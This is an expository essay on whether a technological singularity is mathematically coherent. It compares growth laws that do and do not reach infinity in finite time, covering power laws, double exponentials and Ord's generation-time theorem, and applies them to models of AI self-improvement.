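# Whether a technological singularity is mathematically coherent, and whether stagnation in one dimension can offset exponential growth in another

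## What "singularity" means in mathematics and in talk about technology

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future transition in which technology changes so fast, or machines become so much more intelligent than people, that human life afterwards bears little resemblance to human life before. Computer scientists, futurists and science-fiction writers have argued about it since the 1980s. They borrowed the word from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no value or stops behaving regularly. The borrowed word has caused confusion. Some critics take it to mean that progress will become infinite on a particular date, and they dismiss the idea as absurd. Most proponents reply that they never forecast that. People also disagree about what is supposed to be growing, since some technologies improve quickly while others barely improve.

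### Undefined points and singularities

A function is a rule that gives exactly one output for each allowed input. The function 1/x is defined for every number except 0, because dividing 1 by 0 would require a number k with 0 × k = 1, and no such number exists. As x approaches 0 from the positive side, 1/x grows from 10 at x = 0.1 to 100 at x = 0.01 and 1,000 at x = 0.001. For any positive number M, however large, 1/x is greater than M whenever x is positive and smaller than 1/M. This is what "goes to infinity" means, and infinity itself is never an output of the function. As x approaches 0 from the negative side, the outputs go in the opposite direction, to −10, −100 and −1,000.

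A function can be undefined at a point without growing large near it. At x = 1, for example, (x² − 1)/(x − 1) becomes 0/0, which has no value. But x² − 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1), so at every other input the function equals x + 1. It gives 1.99 at x = 0.99 and 2.01 at x = 1.01. The graph is a straight line with one point missing, and defining the value at x = 1 as 2 fills the gap. Mathematicians call this a removable singularity. The singularity of 1/x at x = 0 is not removable, because no value there would make the function continuous.

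Two other examples matter for later uses of the word. The absolute value of x, which drops the minus sign from negative numbers, equals 0 at x = 0 but isn't smooth there, because its slope jumps from −1 to +1. The function sin(1/x) swings between −1 and 1 faster and faster as x approaches 0, so although it stays bounded, it doesn't approach any single value that could be assigned to it at 0. Mathematicians sometimes call this an essential singularity, a term from the study of functions of complex numbers.

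The first example can describe growth if x is replaced with time. The function 1/(10 − t), with t in years, equals 1 after nine years, 10 after 9.9 years and 100 after 9.99 years. It exceeds every finite value before year 10, which is called a finite-time singularity, or blow-up. The formula gives negative values after year 10 (−1 at t = 11), but a negative amount of technology is meaningless, so the function can describe growth only before year 10.

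### Asymptotes, and why an exponential has no singular date

"Asymptotic" has three uses, two of which describe opposite futures. The curve 1 − e^(−t) (e ≈ 2.718) rises to 0.63 at t = 1 and 0.993 at t = 5, and approaches 1 without reaching it. The level line at height 1 is its horizontal asymptote, and the curve represents stagnation. The curve 1/(10 − t) grows without limit as t approaches year 10, where it has a vertical asymptote, and represents blow-up. The third use describes behaviour as time goes to infinity, so it involves no final date. In t² + 100t, the second term is ten times the first at t = 10 but only a hundredth of it at t = 10,000, and mathematicians say the sum is asymptotic to t².

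Writers on the singularity use "asymptotic" in two conflicting ways. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* uses it for knowledge that levels off below a ceiling on what anyone can know. *The Singularity is Nonsense*, by the critic Tim Tyler, uses it for growth that heads for infinity at a particular date. The term is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether progress approaches a horizontal line at the ceiling or a vertical line at the date.

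Exponential growth has no vertical asymptote. It is growth at a constant percentage rate, and its standard example, e^t, is finite at every finite date. It is about 22,000 at t = 10 and about 2.7 × 10^43 at t = 100. Something that doubles every year takes about ten years to grow a thousandfold, and each further factor of a thousand takes about another ten. It eventually passes any given level, but there is no finite date by which it has passed them all. The curve 1/(10 − t), starting at t = 0, passes every finite level before t = 10, where it has a vertical asymptote.

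The physicist Richard Jones makes the same point in *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, on his blog Soft Machines. Engineers who improve a machine by 20% every year produce exponential growth for as long as they continue, but he observes that a literal singularity would require the percentage itself to keep rising. Even a rising percentage does not guarantee a singularity. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who did most to popularise the singularity, describes "double" exponential growth in computing, in which the growth rate also grows exponentially. The function e^(e^t) has this form and reaches roughly 500 million at t = 3 and 3 × 10^64 at t = 5, but it is still finite at every t.

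Exponentials seem to "explode" at some moment largely because of how people draw them. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, tells of a lake whose owner goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1% of the water. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, and he returns to find the lake covered. Kurzweil calls the stage at which such a trend becomes noticeable the "knee of the curve". Tyler objects that an exponential looks alike at every point, and the algebra supports this. Since e^(t+s) = e^s × e^t, moving along the curve by s is the same as stretching the vertical axis by a constant factor. Plot e^t up to t = 10 and the bend seems to come around 8; plot it up to 20 and the bend moves to about 18, while the curve around 8 looks flat. The date in the lily-pad story comes from the size of the lake, a threshold that is not part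 of the curve and at which the exponential has to stop.

### How the word reached technology

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological change is second-hand. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with the mathematician, his late friend, about accelerating technology and changing ways of life. These seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was summarizing the conversation here. He put von Neumann's preceding remark, about how humanity's interests might shift away from science, in quotation marks, but not this one.

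The remark is a single reported sentence, so little should be built on it. It does not mention intelligent machines. It does use "essential singularity", a technical term that von Neumann and Ulam both knew. Taken strictly, the term describes a point near which a function approaches neither a finite limit nor infinity. That fits a future nobody can extrapolate better than it fits a quantity shooting upwards, but we don't know whether von Neumann intended the technical meaning. Kurzweil later read the remark as saying that human progress is exponential. This goes beyond Ulam's "ever accelerating", and exponential growth has no singularity at any finite time.

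The mathematician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The passage, which Sandberg reprints as one of the founding texts, does not contain the word "singularity". It also doesn't specify how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to design, and the shape of the growth curve depends on those two quantities.

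Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the word to machine intelligence. The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction gives his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as its earliest example. In the column, he described the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as being as impenetrable to understanding as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) called the event "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

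Vinge also wrote of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", an odd phrase if he had a vertical asymptote in mind. He clarified the term at a conference twelve years later. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained the name by two analogies. In mathematics, a singularity is a place that lacks some regularity, "Not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. By this account, the corner in the absolute value of x fits his term as well as 1/x does.

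In the best-known version, Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He explains the word with the graph of 1/x, which grows without limit as x falls towards zero, but twice denies that progress will do the same. Strictly speaking, he writes, "the growth rates will still be finite", though extreme enough to look like a rupture to people without enhanced minds. This is consistent with his forecast that the rate of progress will double every decade, which would make it about a thousand times its initial value after a century. Critics sometimes overlook this. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account of Kurzweil's forecasts, explains that the Singularity takes its name from the point where a function, here the rate of progress, breaks down. It then describes his exponential trend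 without mentioning that an exponential has no such point.

### Which claims need an infinite value

By about 2010 the term had too many meanings to be precise. Sandberg lists nine, including an inflexion point, when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down. Only one, which he calls infinite progress, has a rate of progress that goes to infinity in finite time, and he remarks that "Few, if any" people find it plausible. He allows one exception, the physicist Frank Tipler's theory about the final moments of a collapsing universe. Sandberg complains that the word has led people to assume a mathematical singularity in every version and so to ignore the whole subject as unphysical. Four senses cover most of the debate.

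In the literal sense, some measure of technology has a finite-time singularity, meaning that it passes every finite level before a fixed date. Unlike the other senses, this one gives a date that does not depend on anyone's choice of threshold.

In the sense concerned with prediction, a singularity is a point past which people cannot foresee what will happen. This does not require anything to become infinite. The function sin(1/x), for example, stays between −1 and 1 but cannot be extrapolated to x = 0. The black-hole image behind this sense does not require an infinity either. According to a Long Now Foundation page, the event horizon is the region where light vanishes into the hole, and the singularity is the anomaly at the centre. The horizon blocks the view, and Kurzweil points out that it has a finite size and that forces are finite anywhere one could measure them. Tyler complains that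 futurists never settle which of the two they mean. His more serious objection is that prediction does not fail at a particular date. Small uncertainties grow at different speeds for different things, so some events are unpredictable seconds ahead and others remain predictable for billions of years. This counts against a single point past which the future is unpredictable. It is weaker against Vinge's reason for expecting such a point, because it does not address his argument that inventions would no longer come from human minds and that people cannot model minds better than their own.

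An intelligence explosion, in Good's sense, does not require an infinite value either. Each machine can improve on the one before while the whole series stays below some ceiling, which may still be far above human intelligence. Machines can also surpass humans without accelerating progress. Sandberg formalises a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which human intelligence is constant and machine intelligence rises linearly, as a + bt. If humans are at 100 and machines start at 10 and gain 5 a year, machines draw level after 18 years. The crossing may still come as a surprise, because observers are poor at distinguishing degrees of intelligence well below their own. Tyler doubts that there is one human level to cross, since people vary and machines already beat them at some tasks while trailing badly at others. If he is right, the crossing is spread over a range of dates, but that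 has no bearing on whether anything becomes infinite.

"Singularity" can also refer to the long acceleration that is Kurzweil's main theme. If that growth is exponential, it never reaches infinity on a finite date, and the difficulty is explaining why any date should be special. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil as expecting that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings, a finite level that the curve reaches on a particular date. Someone who cared about a millionfold or a trillionfold increase would name a different year from the same curve. The forecast could still be right, but 2045 would be the date of a milestone, like the date a child's growth chart gives for reaching 1.5 metres.

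### Three questions about coherence

To ask whether a technological singularity is mathematically coherent is to ask at least three things, and the answers need not agree.

The model 1/(10 − t) is well defined up to its singular date, because at every moment before year 10 it has one finite value and one finite rate of growth. Its lack of a value at year 10 is not a contradiction. Year 10 is outside the function's domain, just as 0 is outside the domain of 1/x.

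**Can the world reach the singularity in the model?** The answer depends on resources, physics and how long things take, so algebra alone can't settle it. Jones notes that physicists tend to treat an infinity in a theory as a sign that the theory is missing something. Some growth economists go further and rule out in advance any equation that gives infinite knowledge in finite time. Sandberg thinks this is too strict, because a model can fit the present and near future well even if it stops applying later. He seems right, but the same reasoning means we can't treat the date of the singularity as a forecast.

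The claim about technology requires the world to follow the mathematics all the way to the singularity only if "singularity" is meant literally, not if it means a limit to prediction, an intelligence explosion or a long acceleration.

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering one of these questions as if it were another. Someone who says that nothing physical becomes infinite is answering the question about the world. That point rules out infinite progress, which hardly anyone defends, but it doesn't rule out a billionfold increase. Someone who shows that a hyperbolic equation is consistent is answering the question about the model, and hasn't given any reason to expect anything to happen in year 10.

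All three questions also require a single quantity to plot. Jones doubts there is one, holding that technology is not a single thing and that no simple number describes its progress in general. Computer chips might double in speed every two years while clinical trials take as long as ever. Whether "technology" is then growing exponentially or hardly at all depends on how the two combine to produce what people want from them.

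## Which growth laws reach infinity in finite time

Whether a quantity reaches infinity in finite time depends on how strongly its present size speeds up its growth. Let A be the quantity, such as a population or the capability of AI systems, and dA/dt its rate of increase in units per year. Economists often assume a power law, dA/dt = kA^r, where k is a positive constant and r sets the strength of the feedback. Doubling A multiplies its rate of increase by 2^r, which is 1 if r = 0, 2 if r = 1 and 4 if r = 2.

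*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, explains how r can exceed 1 in recent models of AI research. The models start from an equation by the economist Charles Jones, in which the rate of technological progress depends on the number of researchers, L, and the existing level of technology, A. Researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so L of them contribute only L^λ, with λ at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find, so existing technology contributes A^(1−β), with β above 0. If the number of researchers is constant, r is 1 − β and growth is slower than exponential. If the researchers are instead AI systems and A is their computational efficiency, the amount of research labour is A times the available computing power. A then enters the equation twice, and with computing power constant, r becomes 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger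 than β.

### Solving the power law

To find A at each date, divide both sides of the equation by A^r and add up the changes since date 0, when A was A₀. For every r except 1 this gives

A^(1−r) = A₀^(1−r) + (1 − r)kt.

If r is below 1, the right-hand side rises steadily for ever, so A eventually grows as a power of time, like t² when r = 1/2 and t^10 when r = 0.9. That can be very fast, but the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1), falls towards zero as A rises, so every growing exponential eventually overtakes A.

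If r equals 1, integrating gives ln A = ln A₀ + kt, so A = A₀e^(kt). This is exponential growth at the constant rate k.

If r is above 1, the exponent 1 − r is negative, and it helps to write the solution as

1/A^(r−1) = 1/A₀^(r−1) − (r − 1)kt.

Now the right-hand side falls at a constant speed and hits zero on a definite date. The left-hand side can approach zero only if A grows without limit, so that date is the singularity. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives t* = 1/((r − 1)kA₀^(r−1)). Since kA₀^(r−1) is the percentage growth rate at the start, which we can call g, the formula simplifies to

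t* = 1/((r − 1)g).

Something that initially grows at 2% a year reaches its singularity after 25 years if the exponent r is 3, after 50 if r = 2, after 500 if r = 1.1 and after 5,000 if r = 1.01. The roboticist Hans Moravec showed the same delay in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) by writing the exponent as (n + 1)/n. If A and its growth rate both start at 1, the solution is (n/(n − t))^n, which is singular at t = n. A larger n brings the exponent closer to 1 and delays the singularity, which disappears only in the limit as n approaches infinity, where the formula becomes e^t.

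*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) uses the formula to estimate a date for the singularity. Kendiukhov measures AI by processor performance. He assumes that performance doubles every 18 months and that human engineers are 100 times as capable as the machines they build. Exponential growth closes that gap in about ten years. AI then takes over the engineering, r becomes 2, and the singularity follows about 2.2 years later, around 2030. He points out that a tenfold error in the human lead moves the date by less than five years. The choice of r matters more. If r were 1.1 at the takeover, with the same growth rate, the last stage would take 22 years instead of 2.2, and processor data cannot show what r will be once AI does the engineering. Kendiukhov presents the date as an illustration and a lower bound.

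### When the growth rate rises in jumps

*Financial bubbles* (Sornette and Cauwels, 2014) gives an example of a finite-time singularity that needs almost no calculus. A population of two grows at 2% a year until it doubles, then at 4% until it doubles again, then at 8%, and so on. The first doubling takes 34.65 years (0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.02), and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 2, infinitely many doublings take only 2 × 34.65 = 69.3 years in total.

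The power law with r = 2 also doubles the growth rate whenever A doubles, but it gave 50 years because its growth rate rises between doublings too. A population that has grown by half is already growing at 3% a year under the power law, compared with 2% in the stepwise version. The first doubling therefore takes 25 years instead of 34.65, and 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + ... = 50. If the growth rate jumped after every 10% increase in population, the singularity would come after 52.4 years, and as the jumps got smaller, that time would approach 50 years. In this example the population grows smoothly and only the growth rate jumps. The mathematics changes a good deal when the growing quantity also moves in steps.

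### A test for any growth law

The power law is a convenient family of equations, and nothing guarantees that real growth belongs to it. A more general assumption is dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function. If A is rising at 20 units a year, one more unit takes about a twentieth of a year. In the same way, a small increase dA takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up these times over the whole climb gives

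t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

A has a singularity at t* if this integral is finite, and no singularity at any finite date if it is infinite, as with exponential growth. This is the blow-up condition. For f(A) = kA^r with r above 1, the integral equals 1/((r − 1)kA₀^(r−1)), the same date as before. f must stay positive at every level of A from A₀ upward, since growth stops at any level where f falls to zero.

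Growth is super-exponential if the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, rises without limit as A grows. Within the power-law family, every super-exponential growth law has a singularity. Ord stresses that this does not hold for growth laws in general. His counterexample is dA/dt = A log(A), where log is the natural logarithm.

The equation dA/dt = A log(A) is easiest to solve by substituting u = log(A). The rate of change of u is the percentage growth rate of A, which is A log(A)/A, or u. So du/dt = u, and u grows exponentially. If u starts at 1, then u = e^t and A = e^(e^t), the double exponential that Kurzweil describes. This is finite at every date.

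Squaring the logarithm produces a singularity in finite time. If dA/dt = A(log A)² and u = log A, then du/dt = u², which is the power law with r = 2. Starting from u = 1, the solution is u = 1/(1 − t), so A = e^(1/(1−t)). A is about 7.4 at t = 0.5, 22,000 at t = 0.9 and 2.7 × 10^43 at t = 0.99, and the singularity is at t = 1.

The table gives these two cases along with several others that Ord lists, leaving out constants.

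| f(A) | Growth of A over time | Finite-time singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| constant | t | No |
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A log(A) | e^(e^t) | No |
| A(log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | Yes |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | Yes |
| A³ | 1/√(t* − t) | Yes |
| e^A | −log(t* − t) | Yes |

The last row shows that growth can be unimpressive until just before a singularity. With time in years, A is about 2.3 when the singularity is a tenth of a year away and only 14 when it is a millionth of a year away. It passes 100 about 10^(−36) seconds before the singularity. Under A(log A)², by contrast, A outgrows every hyperbola, and less of its growth comes in the final moment. Only the rows for A² and A³ are hyperbolic, so Ord uses "singular growth" for all growth that reaches infinity in finite time.

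No single function separates the growth laws that reach infinity in finite time from those that don't. If A grows at the rate A log(A) log(log A), it follows a triple exponential, which is finite at every date, and a further nested logarithm gives a quadruple exponential. Moravec studied a version of this sequence and found that raising the last factor to any power above 1 produces a singularity again. Kendiukhov also notes that there is no boundary function, and suggests checking whether f grows faster than A^(1+s) for some positive s. Every growth law that passes this test reaches infinity in finite time, but so does A(log A)², which fails it.

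### Rising growth rates are not enough

Sornette and Cauwels study financial bubbles and treat a rising growth rate as the mark of a hyperbolic path towards a singularity. One of their examples is the price of Bitcoin before its fall in late November 2013. The exponential they fit to the whole rise, at almost 700% a year, is far too steep for most of the period and too shallow at the end. This is good evidence that the price was growing faster than exponentially, but it doesn't show that the price was on course to reach infinity by any particular date, because a double exponential also has a rising growth rate and stays finite at all times.

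Ord's example is a measure of intelligence, A, that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the next and so on. If these are continuous rates and A starts at 1, the growth rate after t months is 0.1t, which gives A = e^(0.05t²). After a year, A has multiplied by about 1,300, or by about 310 if growth compounds once a month. These increases are enormous, but A remains finite after any number of months.

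log(A) rises at A's percentage growth rate, so it can reach infinity by a certain date only if the growth rate goes to infinity as that date approaches. If A follows the curve 1/(t* − t), its growth rate is also 1/(t* − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches t*. A growth rate that rises by a fixed amount each month, or even doubles each month, is finite at every date, and so is A. A bubble can still crash without a singularity in its growth law, because buyers can run out of money.

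### Kurzweil and Moravec on knowledge and computing

Two of the best-known writers on the singularity disagreed about whether technology follows a growth law that reaches infinity in finite time. Both asked what happens when knowledge improves computers and computers produce more knowledge, and neither relied on a power law from economics.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that each addition to world knowledge W multiplies computer speed V, so that V = e^W. If people do all the research at a steady pace, W grows linearly and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer performance. If computers do all the research, then dW/dt = V = e^W, and both quantities reach infinity in finite time. If people and computers both do research, then dW/dt = 1 + V, and growth is slow at first but reaches a singularity later.

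He soon decided that V = e^W was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of adding to its effect. Weakening the link changed less than he expected, since there was still a singularity even with V = e^(√W). V = W gives only exponential growth, with no singularity, but V = W² produces one again. He considered the square because knowledge might increase both the power of each computer and the number of computers, so that total computing power grows as W × W. Adding human work gives dW/dt = 1 + W², whose solution, tan(t), goes to infinity at t = π/2, about 1.57.

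Kurzweil gives his settled view in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He also makes the speed of computation proportional to W and multiplies it by the resources that people devote to computing. But in his model these resources grow exponentially, as e^(ct), independently of W. This makes dW/dt proportional to e^(ct) × W, so W grows as a double exponential.

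The two models differ mainly in where the additional computers come from. If their number is proportional to knowledge, W, then W grows at a rate proportional to W² and reaches infinity in finite time. If they arrive on a schedule that knowledge cannot speed up, W remains finite at all times. Sandberg objects that Kurzweil never explains why the schedule should be independent of knowledge, since better technology makes economies richer and richer economies can buy more computers. He adds that any positive feedback from knowledge to resources would produce a finite-time singularity. That is true if resources grow as any positive power of W, even W^0.01, but not in general. If resources grew as the logarithm of W, the growth rate would be proportional to W log(W), which doesn't produce a finite-time singularity.

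Sandberg describes an older model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, in which money adds AI researchers to a community of computer scientists, and a larger community makes computing power per dollar double sooner. The size of the community, C, then rises at a rate that depends on C², so it reaches infinity in finite time. If computing power initially doubles every four years, cutting spending to a hundredth of its original level only moves the singularity from about 5 years away to about 21.

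Kurzweil's second argument allows knowledge to feed back on itself, but only weakly. He compares knowledge to a network such as the Internet, and estimates that the network's value to each user grows as the logarithm of the number of users. A network with n users is therefore worth about n log(n) in total. Putting the same term into the equation for knowledge gives dW/dt = W + W log(W), whose solution is another double exponential. He rejects a rival estimate by Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, that a network's value grows as n². Metcalfe's rule would have produced a singularity, so Kurzweil's conclusion depends heavily on a rule of thumb about what the Internet is worth to its users. Moravec confirmed that a single logarithmic factor gives a double exponential and that squaring the factor produces a singularity.

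Kurzweil accepts that any power above 1 leads to a singularity. He gives two reasons for preferring the double exponential, and neither is strong. One is that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. But a finite world can't sustain a double exponential for long either. The function e^(e^t) passes 10^80, a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe, before t = 5.3. Both laws must fail at some finite level, so the world's finiteness is no reason to think that one describes the years before that better than the other.

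His other reason is that the historical trend fits. He says that computer power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years mid-century and every year by the time he was writing. Over equal periods, doubling times shrink by a constant factor under a double exponential, for example from 3 years to 1.7 to 1, while under hyperbolic growth they shrink by a constant amount, from 3 to 2 to 1, and reach zero on a definite date. Kurzweil's round numbers follow the hyperbolic pattern, and a straight line through them reaches zero around 2050. But three approximate doubling times can't distinguish the two laws, so this isn't a reason to expect a singularity in 2050.

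### Why measurements over a finite range cannot settle it

Better data would be of limited help, because the blow-up condition depends on f at every level up to infinity. Suppose someone knew f exactly from A = 1 to A = 1,000. As long as f is positive and continuous, A crosses that range in a finite time, whether or not it later reaches infinity in finite time. If f then continues in proportion to A, the remaining time is infinite and there is no singularity, but if it continues in proportion to A², the remaining time is finite and there is one. Both cases are consistent with the same measurements up to A = 1,000. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of f, returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

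Researchers usually summarise such returns with an elasticity, the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by 1%. Under the power law the elasticity is r, so A reaches infinity in finite time if the elasticity exceeds 1. This test can fail for other laws. For A log(A), the elasticity is 1 + 1/log(A), which exceeds 1 whenever A does, yet A never reaches infinity in finite time. At A = 22,000 the elasticity is 1.1. A researcher who measured that value while A was growing at 2% a year, and assumed a power law, would predict a singularity in 500 years. The test can also miss a singularity. For f(A) = e^A the elasticity equals A, so returns appear to be diminishing while A is below 1, but A still reaches infinity in finite time.

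Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and recommends watching how it changes. That is sensible, but the change may be slow. Under A log(A), the elasticity falls from 1.1 to 1.05 only after A has grown another 22,000-fold. Measurement is still useful for ordinary forecasting, since predicting when A will have grown a thousandfold requires knowing f only up to that level. But whether there is a literal singularity depends on the tail of f, which nobody has observed.

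Noise in the data makes the growth laws even harder to tell apart. Suppose two quantities both start growing at 2% a year, one exponentially and the other with r = 1.1. After 50 years the first has multiplied by 2.72 and the second by 2.87, a gap of about 5% that a few errors in the data could hide. After 250 years the multiples are 148 and 1,024, but by then the second quantity is halfway to its singularity. Kendiukhov points out that today's growth rate can't identify the law either, because any law can match it with the right constant k.

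He also simulated hyperbolic growth with random shocks that become larger as A grows. In one set of runs, growth without shocks exploded after 25 periods. With shocks, it exploded after anywhere from about 25 to 200 periods, and in some runs it didn't explode within the 200 periods simulated. Strong shocks also made hyperbolic growth look exponential. Kendiukhov claims that exponential growth cannot be made to look hyperbolic in the same way. This seems doubtful, because a run of positive shocks can make the growth rate of an exponential rise for a while.

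Much of this mathematics is older than Ord's paper. Kurzweil and Moravec had both the double exponential and its fragile boundary by 2003, and Ord says he discovered Kurzweil's use of A log(A) only after arriving at it himself. His contribution is to apply the distinction to recent models of AI research. Many of these models assume a power law, so they can't represent growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. Ord argues that such growth could arise if the A and the log(A) had separate causes, for instance if A counts AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the number of colleagues grows. One might object that the models lose little by leaving it out, because economists already call exponential growth a knife-edge, meaning that a value of r picked at random would almost never be exactly 1, and A log(A) seems even less likely. Ord answers that this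 reasoning assumes a power law in the first place.

Ord concedes that the gap is still narrow. A little duplication of effort could turn A log(A) into A^0.95 log(A), which eventually grows more slowly than any exponential. If these equations captured everything relevant, he would consider super-exponential growth without a singularity little more than a curiosity. But they all assume that an improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, the next system must first be designed, built and trained, and Ord argues that once a model includes this delay, such growth becomes the default.

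## Improvement in discrete steps and the time each step takes

AI improves in rounds because each new system has to be built before it can help with research. Ord compares this with the howl of a microphone that picks up its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. People often can't hear steps that short, and a continuous equation describes the howl well enough, but in AI research the steps can last months or years.

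### Why large gains are not enough

Let A_n be the level of technology after n rounds, and suppose each round adds f(A_n). However fast f grows, it gives a finite output for every finite input, so A remains finite after any finite number of rounds. A could reach infinity only through a single infinite gain or infinitely many rounds.

Under the square law dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years, A goes to infinity at the end of year 1. If A instead increases by A² once a year, it has only reached 2 by then, and over the next four years it reaches 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The number of digits roughly doubles each year, which is double-exponential growth. Even with f(A) = e^A, A stays finite and grows as a tower of exponentials that gains one level per round. When rounds have a fixed length, every super-linear f produces super-exponential growth without a singularity, whereas only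 a narrow range of laws does so in continuous time.

If the rounds are short, A can still grow very fast without ever becoming infinite. Suppose A grows once a day, by A²/365. A is about 84 at the end of year 1, when the continuous curve has its singularity, and two weeks later it has more than 140 digits.

### Ord's theorem

Rounds can take different amounts of time. Ord calls the length of a round its generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He proves that A has a finite-time singularity exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without bound.

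To prove this, suppose the generation times add up to a finite total t*. Then infinitely many rounds finish before t*. If the gains also add up without bound, A passes every finite level before t*, so it has a singularity at t*. If the generation times instead add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and since each gain is finite, A is still finite at that date. If the gains have a finite total, A can never exceed its starting value plus that total, however many rounds there are.

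Both conditions are necessary, and generation times that shrink to zero can still have an infinite total. The standard example is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... Its third and fourth terms together exceed 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on, so the sum grows without limit. If the nth generation instead takes time 1/n^1.01, the total is finite.

Ord uses these two sequences to show how sharp the boundary is. In one process, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits within about two years and one month, yet this process has no singularity. In the other, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The times add up to about 100.6 years and the gains are unbounded, so there is a singularity at that date. But A takes about 64 years to gain its first 100, and has gained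 1,000 only about 40 hours before the end. The process without a singularity is far more explosive for any purpose that doesn't require A to become infinite.

A curve approaches a vertical asymptote only if its slope goes to infinity. Finite improvements that each take a fixed time can't achieve this in finite time, but even small improvements can if the time per step shrinks fast enough. The borderline closely resembles the one for continuous growth. The total time is infinite if the nth step takes 1/(n log n), but finite if it takes 1/(n(log n)²).

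### Doublings that end after four years

In a well-known argument for a singularity, each improvement takes less time than the last. Suppose AI systems take over the research behind Moore's law, and each doubling of computer speed makes them think twice as fast, halving the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) = 4 years, by which time speed would have doubled infinitely many times.

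Ord credits this toy model to Solomonoff, but the series is not in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). That article uses the continuous equations described earlier, in which spending adds AI researchers to the community of computer scientists. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. He instead forecast that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within about 11 years if spending continued at ten million dollars a year.

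Even that finite forecast requires very short rounds. In Solomonoff's equations, the community reaches a hundred times its original size about six weeks before its size becomes infinite, and by then the cost of computing is halving every two weeks. He attributed past cost reductions to radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, but his equations include no delay between inventing such a technology and using it.

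The four-year figure appears in an argument by Yudkowsky. In a reply on the Extropians mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) quoted Yudkowsky's claim that computer power doubles every two "subjective" years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. Once the researchers are computers, each subjective year takes less and less calendar time. Hanson objected that computer power isn't the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown why doublings should follow subjective time. The second objection matters for generation time because, if a new chip needs a factory as well as a design, faster thinking shortens only part of that time.

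Yudkowsky (1998), in a message headed *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, agreed that the scenario was not plausible as it stood. He had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, and wrote that nothing justified continuing the doublings for ever. He still considered it a pessimistic projection, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in intelligence other than speed. These could make rounds much shorter or more productive, but a singularity would still require their length to shrink towards zero. In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked what would happen to Moore's law if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or received sealed computers from 2018. He did not expect the pace to drop to its 1998 level in the first case or to rise tenfold in the second.

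The argument doesn't need speed to double in every round. Ord draws a weaker requirement from Moravec's equations, though these are continuous and contain no explicit generation time. If the machines in round n are n² times as fast as those in round 1, and every round requires the same amount of computation, the rounds take 2 years, 2/4 years, 2/9 years, and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If the machines are only n times as fast, the total is infinite and there is no singularity.

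### A minimum generation time

In the four-year series, the 27th doubling takes less than a second, and infinitely many doublings follow it. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five are unaffected and take 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 46.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month. At month 48, when the singularity would have occurred, speed has multiplied by 64 and is growing exponentially, doubling every month.

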